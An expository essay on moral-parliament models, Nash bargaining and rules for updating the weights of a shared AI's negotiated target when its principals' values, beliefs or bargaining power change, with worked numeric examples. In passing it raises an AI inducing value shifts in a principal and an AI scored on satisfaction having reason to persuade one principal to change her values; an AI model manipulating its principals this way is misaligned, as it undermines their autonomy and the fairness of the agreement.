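# Updating moral-parliament weights and negotiated AI targets when principals' values change

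## Moral parliaments, negotiated AI targets and three ways a principal can change

A negotiated target is a goal, or a rule for combining goals, that several people or groups have agreed a shared AI should pursue. Two charities might run one grant-making system between them, or a family might put one assistant in charge of the household budget. The parties agree at the start how much each one's aims will count, but people change their minds, and the terms may later suit one of them badly. Should the AI then keep pursuing what the parties agreed, or follow what they think now? Much of the useful vocabulary comes from moral philosophers' work on a similar problem, in which one person is torn between ethical theories and has to decide how much each should count.

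### Principals who share an AI

A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an AI acts. The definition in *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that belong to different parties, adds that the agent is accountable to its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. If Claude negotiates for a buyer, the seller's interests still matter and Claude should be honest with the seller, but the seller is not a principal. Anthropic lists three kinds of principal (itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users) and trusts them in roughly that order, but users keep some entitlements that no business can override.

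Instead of sharing an agent, each person can bring their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where users drew on a common resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers competed for an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 for everybody achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. In the clinic, however, separate agents did better than the shared one when given clearer instructions. The experimenters also fixed in advance what each job was worth, which principals with different values would dispute.

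Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the shared agent's task in a general form. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where each U measures how well the action serves one user and each w is an aggregation weight, the number that fixes how much that user's goals count. Hard limits on whose orders take precedence, and on who may see what, rule some actions out beforehand. The weights come from outside the model; somebody has to supply them. When Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models, even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable once users' objectives conflicted. So a shared AI can depart from the agreed weights even when no principal has changed at all.

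Ordinary training already combines people's goals, though nobody negotiates the result. Companies ask many annotators which of two answers they prefer, then fit a single score to the replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fixes trade-offs between conflicting values while hiding how they were made. Under idealised conditions, the score ranks answers by the chance that a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The method treats annotators as interchangeable, so if one of them later changes her mind about her replies, it has no separate term for her that could be revised, whereas a weighted sum over named principals does.

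Take the smallest case. Ada cares about forests and Ben cares about clinics. Their shared AI divides 100 units of money a year between the two. If *f* units go to forests, the target is

w_A·U_A(f) + w_B·U_B(100 − f), with w_A + w_B = 1.

The effect of the weights depends on the shape of the U's. If every unit is worth as much as the last, the sum is linear in *f*, so the AI gives everything to the cause with the larger weight. With weights of 0.6 for forests and 0.4 for the other cause, forests get all 100 units. If each doubling of a budget is worth the same amount (a logarithmic curve), the best split satisfies w_A/f = w_B/(100 − f), which gives f = 100·w_A. The same weights then give forests 60 units and the other cause 40. We assume logarithmic curves and equal initial weights, so each cause starts with 50 units.

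*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a good reason to write the target as a weighted sum. It considers an agent that serves several people, companies or states, and proves that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one principal without doing worse for another. With two principals, Ada and Ben, each policy can be plotted as a point, with Ada's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. If the AI may also pick between policies by lottery, the points fill out a convex shape, and every point on its outer edge has a straight line through it that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights. Efficient bargainers therefore end up with a pair of weights whether or not they think in those terms. The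 proof does not determine which pair they should choose, and it uses Ada's and Ben's utilities as they are at the time of choosing.

### The parliament of Bostrom and Ord

A single undecided person can also assign weights to moral views. She can be unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat in much the same way that she can be unsure whether it will rain. According to *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that such a person should imagine a parliament, and then developed the idea with Toby Ord.

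Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, sketched the moral parliament in a blog post. A person assigns each moral theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain, trading support on one issue for support on another, and then vote. They act as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Under plain majority rule, 51 of 100 delegates could ignore the other 49. Under the supposed lottery, even a small bloc's votes give its preferred option some chance of winning, so large blocs have a reason to offer concessions. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness, would live mostly selfishly but give some of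 her income to research on existential risks.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry for dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates count but clams don't, 10% that all animals count, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, at 50%. In a parliament of 100, 60 delegates firmly oppose the pie and 10 firmly oppose the clams, but nobody much minds the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry. This is an educated guess, because the example doesn't specify how strongly each theory favors or opposes each dish.

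An alternative to bargaining is simply to divide the money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone with x% credence in a theory should spend x% of her resources as it recommends, and they note that philanthropists already distribute billions in roughly this way. This works well for their character Jane when she is torn between funding deworming pills and soup kitchens. But it works badly when she is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer, because half her money goes to fertility and half to contraception, and the two cancel out. Both theories rank buying malaria nets above achieving nothing, so representatives who could bargain would spend everything on nets. Spending on forests and clinics doesn't cancel out, so a plain split is a sensible starting point for Ada and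 Ben.

All these examples show the parliament at a single moment. Newberry and Ord take the credences as given and largely set aside the question of when "moral elections" should happen, but they do discuss how much one session should cover. A parliament that meets separately for each small decision can produce a series of choices that every theory likes less than some other series, because delegates can't trade a concession today for a favour next month. A parliament that meets once to plan a whole life avoids this, but planning a whole life is hopelessly complicated. People also disagree about whether seats should change when credences do.

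### One divided mind and several people

Weighing moral theories and combining people's preferences look like formally similar problems. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) treats theories as individuals and their rankings of options as preferences, and the task in both cases is to find the best compromise. This lets philosophers apply results about voting to moral theories, even though theories are not people.

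If Kira stops believing in the prohibition on pork, 20 seats change hands and no one has a complaint, because she never owed the theory anything. If the shared AI stops funding clinics, Ben does have a complaint, because he made an agreement, may have given something up to get it, and may have rights that no change of weights can remove. He can also keep secrets. Yang and colleagues give each user a private context that other users can't see without permission, and *MPAC* warns that agents serving different principals may have incentives to misreport. The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so its designers can stipulate how they behave, which they can't do with a real person like Ben. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates never find out the lottery is a sham, and mention that one could rule out strategic voting the same way. In a comment reprinted in *Polymath-style attack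 on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom wants to rule out blackmail by stipulation too.

Bargaining power is even harder to carry over. When real parties bargain, the outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Nobody accepts a deal worse than that, and a party with little to gain from a deal can hold out for better terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply bargaining theory to moral theories within a single mind. They write that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical" and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so they choose a disagreement point for the quality of the advice it yields. Ben can't choose his disagreement point that way, because it depends on his savings and his other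 options.

The weights also mean different things. Kira's 20% is how likely she thinks a theory is to be true, so it drops when her confidence drops. Ada's 0.5 is the weight she settled on with Ben, not the probability that she is right about forests. If she loses confidence in forests, the seats in her private parliament move and U_A changes, but her weight in the shared target shouldn't necessarily shrink. She might reasonably expect to keep half the say and use it for something else.

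### Changes in values, in beliefs and in power

Two flatmates split a food budget. One of them comes to think that killing animals for food is wrong and no longer wants to pay for meat. Her values, meaning what she wants or considers good, have changed. Suppose instead she reads that the fish they buy is high in mercury and asks for different fish. She still wants healthy meals, so only a factual belief has changed. Or suppose a friend offers her a cheap room across town. Her values and beliefs stay the same, but she has more bargaining power over the budget because she can now move out.

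A change in Ada's values alters U_A. A change in her beliefs alters what she expects a given number of units to achieve. Critch and Russell also describe each principal's beliefs and utilities separately. A change in her power alters her disagreement point, and bargaining theory gives a way to calculate how far the terms would move if she and Ben negotiated again.

Values and beliefs can be hard to tell apart. One of Kira's theories gives no weight to the welfare of clams. If that is because clams supposedly feel nothing, a discovery about clam nerves should change her order without changing her values. A rough test is whether her earlier self would have made the new choice if she had known the new fact. Some apparent changes are only differences between contexts. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which proposes using one person's credences in ethical theories to guide an AI's decisions, lets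 those credences vary by context, so Ada may sound like a forester on Monday and a doctor on Tuesday without having changed her mind.

The distinction matters because each kind of change gives a different reason for reopening the terms. Say Ada learns that a blight kills the species the AI has been planting. The AI should plant something else, and Ben has no grounds to object, since this serves an aim he accepted from the start. The split itself need not move. With logarithmic curves, even news that halves what a unit buys for forests lowers U_A by the same amount at every value of *f*, so 50 is still best. (Principals who disagree about the facts from the outset are a harder case, for which Critch and Russell prove that efficient weights shift with the evidence.)

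If Ada acquires her own AI and could fund forests without Ben, he has a prudential reason to reopen the agreement, because she may leave otherwise. That reason has no bearing on whether forests deserve more. It may not even be a good one, because people often sign agreements precisely so that relative strength won't decide the matter again every year.

Finally, suppose Ada comes to care about clinics as much as forests. No new fact shows the old plan failing at its old aim, and she is no better placed to leave. The only reason to reopen the terms is that the AI acts for Ada, and she no longer wants what it is doing on her behalf. That seems like a serious reason, but Ben may have made plans around the old terms, and he can't verify that her values have changed. The change may also be an induced shift, one that would not have happened without the AI's influence, rather than part of her natural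 evolution, the course her values would have taken without the AI. An AI can also mislead Ada about a blight, but anyone can check that claim by looking at the trees.

### Four rules for a change of mind

Suppose Ada reports this last change in the third year, after long conversations with the shared AI. She keeps half the say and now divides it evenly between the two causes, so following her would leave 25 units for forests and 75 for clinics. She and Ben could have adopted any of four rules:

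- Frozen weights keep the original weights and values whatever the principals later come to think, so forests stay at 50.
- Tracking weights reset the weights and values to the principals' present views at each decision or review, so forests go to 25 at the next one.
- Contingent terms lay down at the start what happens if specified changes of view occur, so forests might go to 40 under a clause that lets either principal redirect ten units.
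- Screened tracking follows a change of view only if it passes a test of being the principal's own, so forests go to 25 if Ada's change passes and stay at 50 if it fails.

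## Bargaining theory: how values, credences and power each move the agreed terms

The four rules leave forests with anything from 25 to 50 units. Another approach is to ask what Ada and Ben would settle on if they bargained afresh, given what each now wants and could do alone. Economists usually answer with a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Its weighted version picks the outcome that maximises

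(u_A − d_A)^w × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − w).

Here u_A is how well an outcome serves Ada by her own standards, and u_B is how well it serves Ben by his. The d's are their scores at the disagreement point, so each bracket is one party's gain from agreeing. The exponent w, between 0 and 1, is Ada's bargaining weight. When Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the formula to moral theories, w is a person's credence in a theory. Between two people, it could be a share of influence they agreed on at the start.

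Nash derived the version with equal weights from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change the result, and neither must rescaling anyone's scores. Unequal weights require giving up the second condition. Because of the last condition, intensity of feeling does not affect the result. If Ada comes to care ten times as much about forests, the product grows by the same factor at every split, so the best split does not change. In a weighted sum of utilities, the same change would act like a larger weight.

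To keep the arithmetic simple, let every unit of money now be worth as much as the last, so that u_A = f and u_B = 100 − f. An equally weighted sum can't choose between splits in this case, since they all add up to 100, but Nash's product can. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives w/(f − d_A) = (1 − w)/(100 − f − d_B), and therefore

f = d_A + w(100 − d_A − d_B).

Each party first gets what it could have had without a deal, and the two then divide the rest according to their weights. If the weights are equal and neither party could have had anything without a deal, forests get 50.

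### One change at a time

Suppose Ada discovers that she could secure 30 units for forests without Ben, while he would still have nothing without her. Forests now get 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 units, even if she never leaves and values forests no more than before. Each extra unit she could secure alone adds 1 − w units to the forests' share, here half a unit.

This depends on both of them having to consent. Miller, Montero and Vanberg, in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, analysed groups whose talks may collapse after any failed round, leaving each member with a fixed fallback. If agreement must be unanimous, members with better fallbacks get more. Under any weaker voting rule, improving a member's fallback eventually lowers their expected payoff, and in some cases lowers it from the start, presumably because whoever proposes a deal looks for partners who will accept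 less. Experiments with groups of three qualitatively supported the theory. So if Ada and Ben took on a third principal and let majorities decide, Ada's outside option might hurt her.

Suppose instead that the two causes are rival moral theories held by one person, who starts with equal credence in each. If new arguments move her to 30% for forests and 70% for clinics, w falls to 0.3 and forests get 30. The result is the same if her 30% is made up of 10% in one version of the forest theory and 20% in another that ranks every option the same way, because x^0.1 × x^0.2 = x^0.3. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage over following one's most probable theory, which can lose its lead when someone splits it in two. The terms move one for one with the credence, which seems right if the weight is only a degree of belief.

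A change in Ada's values has a stranger effect. Suppose she comes to value a unit for clinics half as much as a unit for forests, a milder change than the one she reported in the third year. Her score is now f + 0.5(100 − f), or 50 + 0.5f. Ben's is still 100 − f, and if talks fail the money sits idle and both score 0. With equal weights, the agreed split maximises the product of their scores, (50 + 0.5f)(100 − f), which equals 0.5(10,000 − f²). This is largest at f = 0, so forests get nothing, although Ada still prefers them two to one.

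Ada now has more to lose from a breakdown. She scores 50 even if every unit goes to clinics, so Ben can ask for a great deal before she would prefer no agreement. Smaller changes in her values have smaller effects. If she values clinics k times as much as forests, for any k up to one half, forests get 50(1 − 2k)/(1 − k), which is about 33 when k is a quarter. Her own score at that split is exactly 50 whatever k is, the same as before her values changed, so Ben gets all the benefit of her caring more about clinics.

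### A reason to hide a change of mind

If Ada had kept quiet about her new values, the split would have stayed at 50 and she would have scored 75 by those values. Telling the truth lowers her score to 50, so she has a reason to hide the change. She also has a reason to resist changing in the first place, because the change reduces forests from 50 units to none, which is a loss by her original values. Ben has a reason to persuade her to change, and so might an AI that is scored on how satisfied its principals are.

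Tracking weights create the same problem even without bargaining. In the third year, Ada cares about both causes equally and her curves are logarithmic, so her ideal is an even split of the whole budget, which the old terms already provide. A rule that follows her new values gives forests 25 and clinics 75, because it counts clinics twice, once for Ben and once for Ada's sympathy with them. Ada values that outcome only as much as an even split of about 87 units, rather than the full 100, so she would do better by not reporting the change in her values.

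Economists have studied misreporting of this kind since the 1970s, mostly for private goods, and *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) reviews the results. The simplest concern attitudes to risk. Suppose Ada cares only about forests, but her score is the square root of f, so she prefers a sure 50 units to a coin toss between 0 and 100. With equal weights and no fallbacks, she then gets 33 units, because she is more averse than Ben to ending up with nothing. If everyone knows what the parties want and only their attitudes to risk are private, each does best to appear as willing to take risks as is credible, whatever the other does. When there is a single good to divide, they end up with equal shares.

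*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) lets two people who are dividing several goods misreport what they want as well. Neither then has a report that is best whatever the other claims. But as Kıbrıs explains, if both report linear utilities and neither can gain by changing their report, they reach an outcome they could have reached by each owning half of everything and trading at market prices. This is fairly reassuring, since mutual lying leads back to something like equal ownership. It is less reassuring for a shared AI, because once Ada cares about clinics, Ben's spending on them benefits her too, which makes clinics a public good. Kıbrıs extends the analysis to public goods and finds that the result needs further assumptions. Without them, two people can settle into lies that leave an available improvement unused.

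One-sided lying is worse, as *Lying in negotiations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows in a very short proof. If Ben is honest and Ada knows his utilities, she can get any outcome that the agreed formula would produce between Ben and some possible partner by reporting that partner's utilities as her own. For instance, if she pretended to dislike clinics as much as she likes forests, her reported score would be 2f − 100, and forests would get 75. Hiding a new sympathy for clinics is a milder response to the same incentive to seem hard to please.

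According to *Lying in negotiations*, the only rules that seem robust to such lies are variants of a lottery whose winner decides everything, and these give up much of what the parties could gain by trading. Another remedy is to use the other side's code, history or reactions to infer what it really wants. A shared AI that has talked with Ada for three years might be able to infer what she wants, but that leaves open whether it should tell Ben what she said in private. If she expects it to, she may stop telling it such things.

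### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Ada's new values reduced forest funding to zero in the case where a breakdown would have left the money idle. If each party would instead spend half the budget alone after a breakdown, Ada would put her 50 units into forests, which she still prefers, and Ben would put his into clinics. Her fallback score would be 50 + 25 = 75 and his would be 50. Giving forests less than 50 would leave Ada worse off than no deal, and giving them more would leave Ben worse off, so forests stay at 50. Ada also no longer has a reason to hide the change in her values, since disclosing it doesn't worsen her terms.

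Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several other disagreement points. The table shows what each would mean for Ada and Ben, with equal weights and Ada's new values.

| If talks fail | Ada's score | Ben's score | Forests get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money sits idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each spends half alone | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| A coin toss picks who spends it all | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Each gets their own worst split of the full budget | 50 | 0 | 50 |

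The idle budget is a fallback fixed from outside, without regard to how the parties rank their options. Such a fallback suits people, who often know what would happen without a deal, but for moral theories it can be arbitrary. If the question is whether to push someone in front of a trolley and the fallback is doing nothing, one theory already has its favourite option, so its representative has no reason to negotiate. An outside fallback can also let a very improbable theory determine the outcome. Suppose there are two options and two theories, with credences of 99% and 1%, and each theory rates its favourite one point above the other option. Suppose also that a breakdown would leave the 1% theory no worse off than its second choice would, but leave the 99% theory more than 99 points below its second choice. The formula then selects the 1% theory's favourite outright, by a condition that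 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive. Between people, someone desperate for a deal does lose out in this way, but it is hard to see why a bad fallback should count against a moral theory.

The last row of the table uses what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the anti-utopia point, which gives each party the lowest score it could get from any available option. This means an option nobody wants can change the result. If Ada and Ben are also free to leave the money unspent, the worst score for each becomes 0, and forests drop from 50 units to none. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar case in which Abdullah, a grant-maker, is unsure whether animals count morally. With equal credences and their numbers, the formula implies that he should fund the eradication of a disease that affects both people and animals. If he also receives an application for a pointless and cruel experiment on rats, which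 both theories rank below the disease project, he should fund cash transfers instead. They suggest avoiding this by taking the worst score only among Pareto-optimal options.

The random dictator fallback, a lottery over who decides, has a different weakness in that it penalises risk aversion. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories value every dollar equally, the lottery fallback leads to a 60/40 split. But if the health theory is risk-averse, with value rising as the square root of the money, its representative would accept a guaranteed 36% in place of the lottery, and its agreed share falls to about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money for being risk-averse, and the anti-utopia point has the same defect.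 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that with linear values, their formula ranks splitting a budget 60/40 equally with giving all of it to one cause on a 60/40 lottery. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

Lloyd objects to choosing a disagreement point by its results and thinks it should follow from what each theory is fairly entitled to. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd, hold the same view. They model the theories as owners in a marketplace, each holding a share of the money equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the owners can't agree, each spends its own share, as in the second row of the table. When there is nothing to trade, risk aversion no longer matters because no theory faces a lottery. Lloyd also has a rule for credences that change between decisions.

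One could object that this assumes a proportional split, when a theory of moral uncertainty ought to explain why proportional shares are fair. It also allows a theory with a large share to ignore one with a small share. Jane's two theories about births could compromise on malaria nets because each held half her money. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines a similar pair with £1,000 and £1, and notes that the richer theory may prefer to carry on and let the other's pound cancel a little of its work.

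Choices that can't be divided are even harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket instead of a share of money. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley would then have a 10% chance of having to do it. One of the three researchers finds that plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to pretend to hold the lottery, as in Bostrom's parliament, but take the option most likely to win.

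Newberry and Ord's question of how much one session should cover also arises here, whichever fallback the parties use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices and is evenly divided between two theories. For each theory, one choice matters a great deal and the other only slightly, and the theories differ on which choice matters more. If she settles the choices separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each. If she settles them together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more to it, and both come close to their best possible score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem because any way of grouping decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bargain over whatever plans she can decide on now. Jenny's case gives Ada and Ben a reason not to reopen a single clause in isolation when one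 of them has changed, since the concession that would offset a revision to that clause may be in another.

Somebody has to enforce ownership among real principals, whereas we can stipulate it for imaginary representatives. If Ada can secure 30 units elsewhere, a clause that gives each principal half the budget doesn't remove that option. Unless the clause also binds her to stay, the outcome of 65 becomes possible again.

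Unlike moral theories, Ada and Ben can fall back on the agreement they already made. Suppose the old terms continue until both consent to new ones. The Ada who half-values clinics then keeps her 75 points and forests keep their 50 units, just as when each party owns half the budget. The two arrangements give different results if she loses all interest in forests and takes up schools. If she owns half the budget, she can move her 50 units to schools without Ben's consent. If the old terms are the fallback, she starts from 0 and he starts from 50, so the formula gives schools 25 and clinics 75. Ben gets half of her share in return for his consent, which is difficult to defend because he never cared about forests and loses nothing when she drops them.

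## Philosophical argument: should seats follow present credences?

Ben could demand something in return when Ada wanted to drop forests, because the old terms stayed in force until he agreed to new ones. This raises the more basic question of whether a bargain made under someone's old views should still count once those views have changed. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for a single person. The main reason for keeping the bargain is that some good trades require one side to give way now and the other later, which works only if the agreement still holds by then.

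In Lloyd's example "Priorities", a woman with equal credence in two theories, T₁ and T₂, has 100 units of money to spend now on goods D and E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E and F. A unit of D is worth 10 points by T₁'s standards and 1 by T₂'s, a unit of E is worth 2 by both, and a unit of F is worth 1 by T₁'s and 10 by T₂'s. If each theory has a delegate who spends half the money on each occasion, both theories get 750 points. If the T₁ delegate spends all the money now and the T₂ delegate spends all of it later, she buys 100 units of D and then 100 of F, and both theories get 1,100.

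### How much one session should settle

A moral parliament that meets anew for each decision can't make this trade. As Newberry and Ord explain, the number of delegates depends on credence alone, so a vote on a single choice can't reflect how much more it matters to one theory than to another. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord regard this as an almost unavoidable result of resisting fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence dominates the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

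Delegates in a single session covering a person's whole life could plan such trades, but the session would be unworkable, and they would have to foresee every change in her credences. They would need a plan for each way her views might develop, weighted by its probability, and she would have to estimate how likely she is to be persuaded by arguments she hasn't heard yet. Newberry and Ord rely on common sense instead and would convene the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options. They leave open when a later session may repeal what an earlier one passed.

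The example of Jenny illustrates a closely related difficulty, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between funding homeless people and reducing the risk of human extinction. On a scale from −10 to 10, both her theories give 9 to the combination of letting two die and funding the work on extinction. If she settles the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each. Each theory's expected score is then 0, and there is a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and funds the homeless, which both theories put at −9.

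Since nobody can plan everything at once, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt want a method that gives much the same advice however a person divides up her decisions. Bargaining fails this test. Its main rival, maximising expected choiceworthiness, adds up how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by credence. This method passes the test as long as the theories agree that the choices are morally separate.

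Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule, which they call decisionism, is to bargain over whatever plans one can decide on now. It handles Jenny's case well, because she can easily decide on both choices together. It is less helpful when people change their minds. Whether Ada can decide today what she will fund in ten years depends partly on whether she will still follow that decision then, and the dispute is about whether she should follow it.

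### Votes traded before the facts are known

Some trades depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Wei Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, imagines a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist. They think the universe is equally likely to support only a limited amount of computation or unimaginably more. If it turns out to be limited, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it turns out to be vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy to stake ten times as much as Eve because he thinks money could do so much more good in a vast universe.

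Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same kind of deal with votes. If Dai had run such a parliament when a vast universe seemed quite possible, the delegates who cared most about the distant future would have traded their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Dai reports that cosmologists' best guess is now a universe limited to something like 10¹²⁰ operations, so those delegates would have almost no votes left. Dai would have to give their theories little influence, even without having lost any confidence in them.

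This is hard to accept, because it makes what a person should do today depend on what she used to believe about physics. Two people with the same evidence and the same moral credences would have to act differently if one of them had once expected the universe to be vast. But before the facts are known, the trade has higher expected value than no trade according to every theory, so a parliament that bans such deals will sometimes follow a policy that is worse by all its theories' standards.

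Nobody has the same trouble with Tom and Eve themselves. Eve risked losing $100,000, so Tom still owes her the money even though they now know more cosmology. It is much less clear that a person could owe such a debt to her own egoism.

### Why the old contract buys 75.21 units and hindsight buys 55.04

Lloyd examines the problem with exact numbers in the case "Risk". A woman again has equal credence in two theories, T₁ and T₂. She has 100 units to spend now on goods G and H. She also has a 20% chance of later receiving another 100 units, which she would have to spend on goods I and J. The table shows what a unit of each good is worth.

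| Good | When she can buy it | Points for T₁ | Points for T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Now | 2 | 1 |
| H | Now | 1 | 2 |
| I | Later, if the money comes | 1 | −6 |
| J | Later, if the money comes | −16 | 1 |

Without a deal, each delegate controls half the money and she buys 50 units of whatever is on offer. J is a disaster by T₁'s standards, so the T₁ delegate offers to buy H now instead of G if the T₂ delegate will later buy some I instead of J.

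If 50 units move from G to H, T₁ loses 50 points and T₂ gains 50. For each unit that later moves from J to I, T₁ gains 17 points and T₂ loses 7. But the money has only a one-in-five chance of coming, so the delegates divide those last two figures by five, giving 3.4 and 1.4. The T₁ delegate therefore wants at least 50/3.4 = 14.71 units moved to I, and the T₂ delegate will accept at most 50/1.4 = 35.71. The T₁ delegate would have bought 50 units of I anyway, so the total for I must be between 64.71 and 85.71.

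To pick a point in that range, Lloyd considers the deals that both delegates would accept and that can't be improved for one without hurting the other. Each delegate ranks these deals, and Lloyd chooses the one whose lower ranking of the two is as high as possible. Here that is the midpoint, 75.21. The Nash solution is the same because both scores change at a constant rate along the range.

If the money arrives, the Obvious Response, as Lloyd calls it, is to keep the contract and buy 75.21 units of I and 24.79 of J. He prefers the Nonobvious Response, which is to follow the contract the delegates would have agreed to at the start if they had known the money was coming. They would then have counted the later points in full. The T₁ delegate would have needed only 50/17 = 2.94 units moved, and the T₂ delegate would have moved at most 50/7 = 7.14. The range for I shrinks to between 52.94 and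 57.14, with a midpoint of 55.04.

So the T₂ delegate gives up 5.04 units instead of 25.21. The original number was exactly five times as high because the promise had only a one-in-five chance of coming due.

Lloyd argues for the lower figure because T₁ shouldn't benefit from the woman's earlier ignorance. Otherwise, she would be living under the "dead hand" of her past evidence. The same reasoning resolves Dai's puzzle. If the delegates had known that the universe was limited, they would never have sold their votes in limited universes, so they can have those votes back.

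But the T₁ delegate took a gamble too. There is a four-in-five chance that the money never comes, in which case T₁ loses 50 points and doesn't get them back. The next table shows each theory's expected points at the start, before anyone knows whether the money will come. Lloyd gives the first two rows, and the third follows from his formulas.

| How she treats the deal | T₁ expects | T₂ expects |
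|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 100 |
| She keeps the old contract | 35.71 | 114.71 |
| She rewrites it with hindsight | −32.86 | 142.94 |

A deal that she will rewrite with hindsight is worse by T₁'s standards than no deal. Lloyd himself notes that the T₂ delegate has in effect sold insurance against J. Few people would buy fire insurance if the insurer could wait for a fire and then cut the payout to what he would have offered had he known about it.

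### Recomputing every past bargain

Lloyd then applies the same idea to changes in moral credence. Suppose the T₁ delegate gives something up today in return for a favour later, and in the meantime the woman shifts much of her credence from T₁ to a new theory. Lloyd thinks T₁'s claim to the favour should shrink, because she has largely abandoned the theory and shouldn't be ruled by her past credences either.

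Under his rule, she acts as if she had always had her present credences and evidence. In every choice she has ever faced, each theory gets a share of her resources equal to her credence in it today, along with all the evidence she has today. The delegates bargain over the whole sequence of choices, and she does what their bargain prescribes for the present one.

Suppose that in "Priorities" she has already bought 100 units of D when her credence in T₂ falls from 50% to 20%. Under the old contract, she would now spend all 100 units on F. If she ignored the past and split the new money by her present credences, F would get 20. Lloyd's rule reruns both rounds with shares of 80 and 20. The deals both delegates would accept run from 100 units of D and 22.5 of F to 90 of D and 100 of F. The deal halfway along has 100 of D and about 66 of F, so she buys 66 units of F and spends the rest on E. F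 still gets much of what the old contract would have given it, which seems sensible.

The rule gives a much worse result in a slightly different case. Suppose she starts out certain of T₂, spends the first 100 units on E, as T₂ recommends, and then moves to equal credence in both theories. If she had always been evenly divided, she would have bought D first and F second, so under the rule she should now spend everything on F. Both budgets then go to what T₂ favours, even though T₁ has half her credence. Lloyd does discuss someone who ought to have bought D but didn't. He replies that T₁ still got what it was due, because it determined what she ought to have done. That reply doesn't work here, since E was the right purchase by her credences at the time. A rule that depends on her past choices should probably take account of what she actually bought.

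Dividing money by present credences can also penalize saving. Suppose the T₁ delegate spends its money at once and the T₂ delegate saves for a better opportunity. If she redivides all the money by her present credences at each choice, the T₁ delegate gets half of the T₂ delegate's savings, unless the T₂ delegate has bought a promise that it won't take them. She could keep a separate account for each theory, but she would still need a way to move money between accounts when her credences change. If she moves 1% of the total for each percentage point of change, a theory she still takes fairly seriously can end up in debt. For example, a theory whose account holds 10% of the total when her credence in it drops from 30% to 15% would owe 5% of the total.

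Lloyd has a better argument for following present credences, based on the value of moral inquiry. Suppose a woman with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of money to spend on X, Y or Z. T₁ gives X 10 points a unit and Z −10, T₂ does the reverse, and both give Y 9. The delegates agree to spend everything on Y, which scores 900 points under each theory. An infallible oracle then offers to tell her which theory is true, for a fee. If she asks, the true theory gets all her credence and all her money, and scores 1,000 points minus the fee. Lloyd stipulates that each delegate is certain of its own theory, so both expect to win and are willing to pay any fee below 100 points.

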